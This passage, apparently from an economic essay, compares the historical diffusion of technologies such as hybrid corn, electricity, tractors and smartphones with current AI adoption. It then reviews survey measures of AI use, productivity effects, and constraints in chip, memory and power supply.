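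Mansfield then found that the growth rate, $b$, was higher for more profitable innovations and lower for those that needed a larger investment relative to a firm's assets. He measured profitability as the longest payback time that firms in the industry would accept, divided by the innovation's actual payback time. Each increase of 1 in this ratio raised $b$ by 0.53. When $b$ is 0.5, adoption takes about nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. Increasing the ratio by 1 cuts that to just over four years.

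These studies describe curves that were nearly complete. Griliches set the ceilings by hand, and every firm eventually adopted all the innovations Mansfield studied. A technology's early growth fits a ceiling of 30% adoption about as well as one of 100%. The samples also leave out technologies that failed, so they can't show how likely a promising technology is to spread.

### Two centuries in many countries

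People arguing about AI often cite an average adoption lag of about 45 years. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country. The estimate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Use tends to grow fastest just after a technology arrives in a country, so the bend in the graph of use over time shows roughly when it arrived.

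Technologies took an average of 45 years to reach a country, but the lag varied widely. In a 2008 draft, where the average was 47 years, Comin and Hobijn reported a standard deviation of 39 years. The average includes poor countries and nineteenth-century inventions, and it doesn't measure how long a technology took to spread within a country after it arrived. It is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI could transform the American economy, where much of the technology is being developed. Their finding that newer technologies arrived faster, a trend that began long before computers, is more relevant.

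*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures separately when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how intensively they were used there. Delays in arrival shrank most in the countries that used to be slowest. But non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones on average, and this gap was wider for recent technologies than for old ones. In the paper's model, these two patterns account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820, and the widening gap in intensity accounts for the twentieth-century part.

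*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that the spread of technologies no longer follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve once the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. The number of people with a telephone eventually levels off, but the number of calls they make can keep growing.

The WIPO paper extends the data to 31 technologies and includes some recent ones.

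| Technology | Starting year | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag has fallen, but the table exaggerates by how much. It measures the lag for electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but for 4G from the commercial launch, which came after years of development. The data also end in 2023, so the measured lag for a technology from 2009 can't exceed 14 years, even if some countries take longer to adopt it.

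Fink and colleagues report that developing countries have begun to catch up in intensity too, with 4G at 135% of the level in advanced economies. They measure older technologies, such as telephones and tractors, by equipment or output, but they measure mobile networks by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not those people own a phone. The apparent catch-up in 4G therefore mostly reflects where companies have put up masts.

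### The electrification of factories

Factory electrification is the best-known case of a technology that arrived long before its benefits. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made it famous in 1990 with *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a short paper about why computers had done so little for measured productivity. A longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, treated both machines as "general purpose engines" around which whole systems of production take shape.

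Thomas Edison opened generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. Yet by 1900, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Only 3% of homes had electric light, a figure *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes from David's paper.

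A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned a steel shaft along the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so every machine stopped if the engine did. Carrying power far was wasteful, so owners built the factory on several floors around the engine and placed each machine where a belt could reach it. The belts all ran at the same speed, according to the History News Network's account of David's paper.

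At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. Others used several motors, each driving a group of machines. These changes saved some fuel but did little for productivity, because the work was still arranged around the old power system. Many owners also had steam equipment that still worked and little reason to scrap it before it wore out.

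The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Wires can go almost anywhere, so a factory no longer needed heavy overhead shafts or a building strong enough to hold them. Buteau, summarising David's argument in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, explains that firms could move to lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. Workers could stop one machine for repair while the rest kept running. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) writes that the whole change from shafts to individual motors took place between 1880 and 1930, and considers the energy savings less important than the extra output that industry got from the same labour and capital.

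Electric motors supplied about half of factory power by around 1920 and 80% by 1930. These figures and the one for 1900 lie close to a single logistic curve with $b$ at about 0.15, which implies that going from 10% to 90% took about 30 years, at the slow end of the usual range. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations. Economists now use the term "productivity J-curve" for such a delay in measured gains while firms invest in the changes a technology needs.

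Electricity's contribution to the surge is harder to establish. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that the original census records for individual factories were destroyed, so economists have mostly had to compare whole industries. The paper instead assembles factory-level records from North Carolina for 1905 to 1926.

David noted that 1990 was about as long after the first microprocessors as 1900 was after the first power stations. A similar comparison for AI depends heavily on the starting date. At the end of 2026, AI will be as old as electric power was in 1885 if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or in 1895 if we count from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. Electricity's large productivity gains were still decades away in both years, so AI's weak effects so far are little evidence against large gains later.

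### Were the tractors late?

Histories like this make slow diffusion look like a failure caused by farmers' and factory owners' habits, ignorance or lack of credit. The tractor used to be a standard example. American farmers could buy one from about 1910, but most kept their horses for decades. One economist calculated that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't.

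Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether farmers had made a mistake by adopting tractors slowly. In their model, habit, ignorance and credit problems don't hold farmers back. Farmers can rent any machine or animal for any length of time, and each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land. The economists fed in actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, along with an index of tractor quality that they estimated from the features and prices of nearly every tractor on sale. The number of tractors in the model closely followed the historical S-curve.

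Tractors spread slowly at first because early models were poor and the labour needed to farm with horses was cheap. Tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractors spread fastest. The model has about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and the shortfall is severe if quality is held at its 1910 level instead. The pace at which farmers actually bought tractors would have been slow only if a 1910 tractor had been as good as a 1960 one.

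The model fits the data closely partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its values to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity every year to match total output. They also smoothed prices over five years, which partly stands in for the cost of switching. The path between 1910 and 1960 is a better test of the model. Over that period, it also matched farm employment and land prices reasonably well, though it wasn't designed to explain them.

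The result also takes the slow improvement of tractors as given, so it doesn't explain that part of the delay. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) distinguishes two sources of delay in the tractor's spread. A machine can be slow to reach more farms (scale) or slow to become useful for more kinds of work (scope). Widening the tractor's scope took engineering work, which farmers' eagerness could not replace.

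The study still undermines the common inference that if a technology took 30 years to spread, people need 30 years to accept something new. Griliches later described time as "essentially exogenous" in his logistic curve, meaning that adoption in the equation rises simply because years pass. If the causes are actually quality and cost, a technology that improves ten times as fast could spread much faster among the same cautious people. Manuelli and Seshadri leave open how far their result generalises, though they suggest that diesel locomotives and nuclear power followed a similar pattern.

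### Faster cases

Smartphones are a modern example of fast adoption. Roughly a third of American adults owned one in 2011 and three quarters in 2016. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that pace takes about 12 years to go from 10% to 90%. This is fast for a whole population, but hybrid corn spread at least as fast even in the slowest districts, and Iowa's farmers adopted it in about a third of the time.

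Hybrid corn and smartphones shared some advantages. Farmers already bought seed every year and people regularly replaced their phones, so neither group had to scrap something that could have lasted decades more. Farmers could plant hybrids with the same equipment on the same land. Smartphones used mobile networks that companies had already built for ordinary phones, and most people already knew how to make a call on a mobile phone.

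Personal computers lacked most of these advantages. According to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), computers took 20 years to reach most American homes after the first mass-market model appeared in 1981. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households, because someone had to run a line to each farm.

### What carries over to AI

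AI has most of the features that made earlier technologies spread quickly. Appel and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, name three: it runs on existing digital infrastructure, people can use it by typing or speaking, and it improves rapidly. The first spares users the cost that slowed the firms Mansfield studied, although AI companies and their suppliers still have to buy heavy equipment.

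AI is easy to try because people can use it through ordinary language. A corn farmer got one result a year, while an office worker can test a chatbot on a real task in minutes. In the Bass equation, this would mean a higher $p$, and early uptake of AI has been faster than that of the internet. But Griliches's point about sampling also applies. If an AI system is usually excellent but occasionally makes a serious error, a few good answers don't show whether it is safe to rely on. A law firm might need to test hundreds of cases to find out how often the system invents a precedent.

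The tractor example suggests that rapid improvement should speed up AI adoption, because AI becomes worth using for more tasks every few months. But rapid improvement can also give buyers a reason to wait. In the tractor model, expected improvements raise the cost of owning a machine today, because it will lose value when a better one comes out. Most AI users avoid this problem by paying monthly or per use, though a company that spends a year building its own software around one model still faces some of it.

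Adapting a technology to local conditions slowed its spread in the past, and still does. The method of breeding hybrid corn was available long before Alabama had suitable seed. Somewhat similarly, a general-purpose model needs an organisation's records, rules and unwritten knowledge to do useful work there. Appel and colleagues suspect that collecting this context may be a bottleneck for some firms, which would have to modernise their data first. Unlike hybrid corn, AI may help with its own adaptation.

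The need to reorganise also slows adoption. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every approval step is doing roughly what factory owners did when they attached an electric motor to the old shaft. But an office procedure is much easier to replace than a four-storey mill, so thirty years looks too long for AI that does office work, if organisations are willing to change. That timescale is more plausible for physical work, where robots are expensive and the buildings were designed for something else.

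Low wages could also slow AI's spread. Cheap farm labour in the early 1930s kept horses competitive with tractors. If AI displaces many workers and their pay falls, hiring people becomes cheaper, and firms that haven't yet automated have less reason to do so. This effect would weaken as AI became cheaper, much as tractors improved until horses couldn't compete even when wages were low.

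## How quickly AI is being taken up now

Estimates of the share of organisations that used AI in 2026 range from about a fifth to nearly nine tenths, mostly because surveys count different things.

### What each measure counts

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Every firm with employees counts equally, regardless of size.

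That matters because large firms use AI more. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026). A hypothetical town might have 99 shops with five workers each and one factory with 500. If the factory and 17 of the shops use AI, 18% of the town's firms have adopted it, but 59% of its workers have an employer that uses it.

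In the real data, weighting has a smaller effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. But in the Atlanta Fed's November 2025 survey of executives, the firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force. Allen thinks that different samples and units explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. But weighting by employment closes only 14 of those 60 points, so much of the rest probably has other causes. Allen mentions that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use.

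Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, uses payments to measure adoption instead. Its index counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% did in September 2026, in a sample of more than 85,000. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the sample contains only Ramp's customers. The index also misses free tools and AI built into other software, and it includes subscriptions that nobody uses. Payment data can also show low adoption. In JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, only 6.5% of small firms that started up in 2025 paid for an AI tool in their first month, although that was four times the share among firms that started in 2023.

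The consulting firm McKinsey reports the highest figure. Nearly nine in ten of its 1,719 respondents, in 97 countries, said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, where they could answer yes even if only one marketing team used AI regularly.

Other adoption figures come from surveys of workers. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that 45.2% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024. In Gallup's February 2026 poll, half of employees used AI at work in some form and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

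| Measure | Who is in it | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | US firms with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| The same, weighted by employment | Workers at those firms | Their employer used AI | 32% (winter 2025–26) |
| Ramp's index | Ramp's US customers | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
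| McKinsey's survey | Respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (mid-2026) |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Use of generative AI for their job | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |

### Two changes to the Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the reported rate jumped from about 10% to about 18%, though few firms had changed what they did. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services. A furniture factory that uses AI to write its advertisements would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. A consultancy could have answered yes to both, because writing is often its product.

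The second change followed a presidential order. Willison noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that since 19 October the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The bureau also replaced the examples, which had included machine learning and voice recognition, with marketing, product design, coding and customer service. The odd name might lead some firms to answer no, while the more familiar examples might lead others to answer yes.

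The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, compared with 24.6% just before. The rate had already moved by as much as 1.4 points between consecutive surveys, so there is no visible break so far. But each firm answers only once every twelve weeks, and most had not yet seen the new question when those results came out.

### How long the rest would take

The wording stayed the same between the surveys ending on 16 November 2025 and 4 October 2026, while the national rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. The two dates are 0.88 years apart. With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic curve gives a growth rate of

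$$b = \frac{\ln\frac{0.246}{0.754} - \ln\frac{0.173}{0.827}}{0.88} \approx 0.5$$

At that rate, the share of American firms using AI would take about nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. It would reach half by the end of 2028 and 90% in 2033.

Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of firms answered yes to the old question in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, which also makes $b$ about 0.5. The new wording raised the share of firms answering yes but doesn't seem to have much changed how fast that share grows.

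The inputs come from Kent Applied's copy of the data. They broadly agree with the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which gives a range of 17% to 20% for December to early May. A more serious problem is that less than a year of data is too little to fit a curve reliably. From mid-November to mid-April, $b$ was about 0.4, which implies that adoption would take 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%. From mid-April to early October, it was about 0.6, which implies seven years.

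The ceiling is also a guess. If only half of firms will ever use AI, the same data give a $b$ of about 0.7. Adoption would then rise from 5% to 45% of all firms in just over six years and level off soon afterwards.

Workers' answers suggest a slower spread. The rise from 33.3% to 45.2% took seven quarters, so $b$ is about 0.3, and going from 10% to 90% would take 15 years, the usual pace of earlier innovations. Some jobs may have little use for a chatbot, which would lower the ceiling and raise this estimate of $b$ too.

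AI adoption has slightly exceeded firms' expectations. In the surveys up to early May 2026, at most 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by 1 November 25.0% were using it. Earlier in the series, according to TechInformed, adoption first fell short of firms' expectations and then grew faster than they expected.

A nine-year path to 90% adoption could overstate how fast the economy will change, because a firm counts as an adopter even if it only used AI to summarise one document in two weeks. It could also understate the speed if a few firms that rely heavily on AI grow and take business from the rest.

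### Hours of use

The share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. But the share of all working hours that AI assisted rose only from 4.1% to 6.3%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. If that share followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would reach 50% in about ten years.

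Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the savings they report add up to 2.2% of all working hours, up from 1.4% in late 2024. Dividing 2.2% by 6.3% suggests that an hour with AI does the work of about an hour and 20 minutes without it, a slightly larger gain than the 25% in the early American figures. But people may be poor judges of how long a task would have taken, and their answers don't show what they did with the time they saved.

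Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure of uptake as AI changes. People work alongside a chatbot while they use it, but an agent can work alone all night after a few minutes of instruction, which would hardly raise the share of working hours that AI assists.

The same survey now covers individual tasks. Bick, Blandin and Deming showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026) describes AI use as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations. But among the people who perform a given task, the share who use AI for it is above half for fewer than 3% of tasks, and it never exceeds 70%. Even in occupations where almost everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

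Some of the differences between occupations in generative AI use are predictable. About 87% of computer scientists use it, compared with about 5% of animal caretakers. But forecasts were far off for some occupations, such as medical secretaries, 17% of whom use it against a predicted 61%. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted rate. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. If experience is the cause, workers will use it for more tasks over time even if the models don't improve.

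### The heaviest users

A small group of firms spends far more on AI than the rest. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the top 1% of firms spent $7,205 per employee on AI in August 2026. At that rate, they would spend about $86,000 per employee a year, enough to pay another member of staff. Ramp's economist attributes the vast majority of the model companies' business revenue to this group.

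Spending at the top had fallen 9.7% from July. August holidays may explain part of that, and the estimate is volatile because the group is small. The effective price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies charge for, was 41% below its March peak, so a firm spending the same amount would have been getting about 70% more text. Use can keep growing while spending stalls, but Ramp found that adoption by new customers was also slowing.

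Large organisations also lead in the use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the write-up of McKinsey's survey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Use is also uneven between countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps between the United States and Europe and within Europe. Differences in the mix of workers and firms explain an important part of these gaps, and adoption is higher where firms actively encourage their staff to use AI. Global differences are wider. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues reported that use of Anthropic's Claude was 4.6 times as high in Singapore as the country's working-age population would suggest, and about a quarter as high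 in India. Those figures cover only one company's users and are more than a year old, so they are a rough guide at best.

### Effects on jobs and output

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on AI's effects inside firms. Working with central banks, the researchers surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. But more than 90% reported no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee.

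The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Those in the United States expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's forecast and far above Acemoglu's. Employees in the American survey expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives know their own firms well, but most had not yet seen the effects they were predicting.

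American firms told the Census Bureau much the same thing about jobs. In its winter 2025–26 supplement, 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Tabarrok finds one sign of change. Among firms where AI had taken over some employees' tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Only about a tenth of firms that use AI say it has taken over any employees' tasks, so that 7.1% amounts to about one American firm in 800.

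For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The workers reported saving about 3% of their time. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of agents that can finish a day's work.

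National productivity figures are harder to interpret. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares two measures for the year to the first quarter of 2026. Output per hour rose by about 2.5%. But it can rise because firms work their existing staff and equipment harder, and a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect grew by only 0.07%. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. They think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI.

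In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues report that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, to a similar degree in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth. Industries such as software may have been growing quickly and adopting new tools quickly for the same reasons.

In July 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, roughly estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Workers in the American survey reported saving 2.2% of their hours. If both figures are about right, roughly three quarters of the saved time has not turned into measured output. Furman also divides firms into three groups. Most barely use AI, some are still paying people to work out how to use it, which lowers their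 productivity for now, and perhaps a tenth have learned how and made large gains. A productivity J-curve could therefore be starting even though the average gain is close to zero.

AI has had a clearer effect on spending. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. The investment is huge, but most of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports don't add to American output.

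A year earlier, Furman had calculated that annualised growth in the first half of 2025 would have been just 0.1% without data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). That calculation simply removed one category of spending from the accounts. The new simulation also allows for imports and for the higher interest rates that the extra demand brings, which hold back other investment such as housing. Neither figure measures what AI does for its users, since building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever runs a model there.

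### Revenue and forecasts

AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown very fast. Carollo and colleagues find that the firms that make the models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two had reached $100 billion by July.

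Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

These errors are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will stall. They are weaker evidence about how fast AI will spread, because a mathematics score measures what a model can do rather than how widely it is used. The share of American firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points during roughly the year in which models overtook Todd's forecast.

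Revenue is better evidence, since customers have to think the product is worth paying for. But a firm that spends $86,000 per employee adds far more to revenue than one with a few subscriptions, so revenue can rise rapidly while most firms change little. It is also still small relative to the economy. A hundred billion dollars is about 0.3% of American GDP, and many of the customers are in other countries. The value to users could be much larger than the price they pay, but productivity figures don't yet show it.

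The concentration of spending supports the AI Futures Project's view that the boldest adopters matter more than the average firm, but it doesn't show that others will follow them quickly. If most of the heavy spending goes on writing software, where AI works especially well, other industries may have no reason to spend as much until AI becomes as useful to them.

### Whether AI is the fastest-spreading technology

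Bick, Blandin and Deming compared how fast generative AI, personal computers and the internet spread after each technology's first mass-market product. By late 2024, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer had. When use at home is included, it had spread faster than both earlier technologies.

The comparison favors AI in one respect, because anyone with a phone or a computer could try ChatGPT for free, whereas an early personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars. This helps explain why 45% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. No earlier technology in these comparisons spread as quickly at the start.

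Since then, the pace has been less unusual. Use among adults rose to 62% by May 2026. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that makes $b$ about 0.4, and going from 10% to 90% would take 11 years. By the same calculation, smartphones took about 12 years, even though people had to buy them. Iowa's farmers switched to hybrid corn in about four years.

For use at work, then, the evidence supports a tie with the personal computer.

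## How chips, memory and electricity limit the amount of AI that can run

Companies need computing capacity, or compute, to train and run AI models. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every running copy occupies expensive chips, which were in short supply in 2026. The shortage hardly affects someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, but it could hold back AI that does whole jobs, because that work takes far more compute.

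### The supply chain

Chip production grows only as fast as its slowest step, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Production starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make logic wafers, the silicon discs that it cuts into processors. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI processors, and TSMC makes nearly all of them.

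A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed it data very quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called packaging. The finished chip goes to a data centre, which needs a grid connection or its own generators.

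Making a chip takes months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic wafer about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages the chip about 8 weeks before. Expanding the capacity to make chips takes much longer. Most of the times in this table come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI.

| Step | Main suppliers | Time to expand | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | 12 to 18 months for delivery | Tight |
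| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC, about 90% | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4 to 5 for a new one with permits | Short, and TSMC expects a worse shortage in 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2 years or more | Very short |
| Packaging | TSMC | About a year to double output | Tight, but growing fast |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | 1 to 2 years, up to 3 for the largest | Varies by site |
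| Electricity | Utilities, or the data centre's owner | 2 to 6 years for a large power plant | Short in some regions |

TSMC has more influence than any other company on how many AI chips the world gets, and it has been cautious about investing. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the chip shortage to 2023 and 2024, when the company's investment fell slightly even though ChatGPT had set off a rush to build data centres. Investment rose to $41 billion in 2025. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced plans to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year and said he was very nervous about it. Wei expected the money to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because a new factory takes two to three years to build.

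This caution makes sense for TSMC. Nearly all its costs are in its factories, and an idle factory costs about as much as a busy one. If TSMC builds too little, it loses some sales, but the cloud companies that can't get chips may lose far more. Stratechery argues that only a serious competitor would make TSMC build faster, so its customers should give orders to Samsung or Intel. But each customer has good reason not to go first, since moving a chip to another manufacturer takes years and the chip might turn out worse.

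By October, TSMC had raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion. The company had about 25 construction projects around the world, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of its earnings call. They include an additional factory in southern Taiwan that should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC was also discussing Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies, though it insisted on running any plant it took part in. Even so, the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year.

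The outlook for memory is no better. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and has signed long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Schoon (2026), in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*, describes the company as sold out through 2029, which is a much stronger claim. Memory makers benefit from forecasts of a long shortage, which encourage customers to sign long-term contracts. But Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also finds shortages across several industries, and warns that the rush to build could end in overcapacity.

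### How the bottleneck has moved

Packaging was the scarcest step in making AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which estimates how much of each component the four big American chip designers use. The four used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging during that period. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and the four designers' share fell to 80–85%.

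Memory then became the bottleneck. Newer chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the earlier H200. In the second half of 2025, the four designers used nearly all the available high-bandwidth memory. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

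Advanced logic wafers have been less of a constraint because phones and personal computers use them too. AI chips took only about 11% of the supply in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. That can't continue for long, because if AI's need for wafers doubled every year and total output stayed the same, its share would reach 22% in 2026, 44% in 2027 and 88% in 2028. Epoch AI expects these wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

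Packaging was also still in short supply in July 2026, as were advanced wafers, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026). But the main shortage has moved from packaging, where TSMC could double capacity in a year, to steps that take at least two years to expand, so it will probably be harder to relieve this time.

Wei said in January that cloud companies were short of chips rather than electricity, which many people had expected to be the next bottleneck. The companies had told TSMC that they had been working on their power supply for five or six years. In October, TSMC repeated that demand exceeded supply, even after allowing for power and its customers' finances, and 박 reports that the company had sent a team to check on American data centres. TSMC has an interest in saying that chips are what everyone needs, but it would also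 lose a great deal by building factories for chips that nobody could plug in, so its view deserves some weight.

### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Its *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their rated number of 8-bit operations per second, so the measure doesn't account for differences in memory, which can matter more in practice.

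Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026) estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. That is down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but doesn't consider them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chip, Rubin.

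These figures describe new capacity. The total stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), with perhaps 16 million installed and running. So about 13 million must have been sold that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would add another 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year.

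The leading AI companies have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total stock has grown. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of that stock at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached its share by roughly quadrupling its compute each year. If both companies kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that another year of fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI data centres, from perhaps $1 trillion a year.

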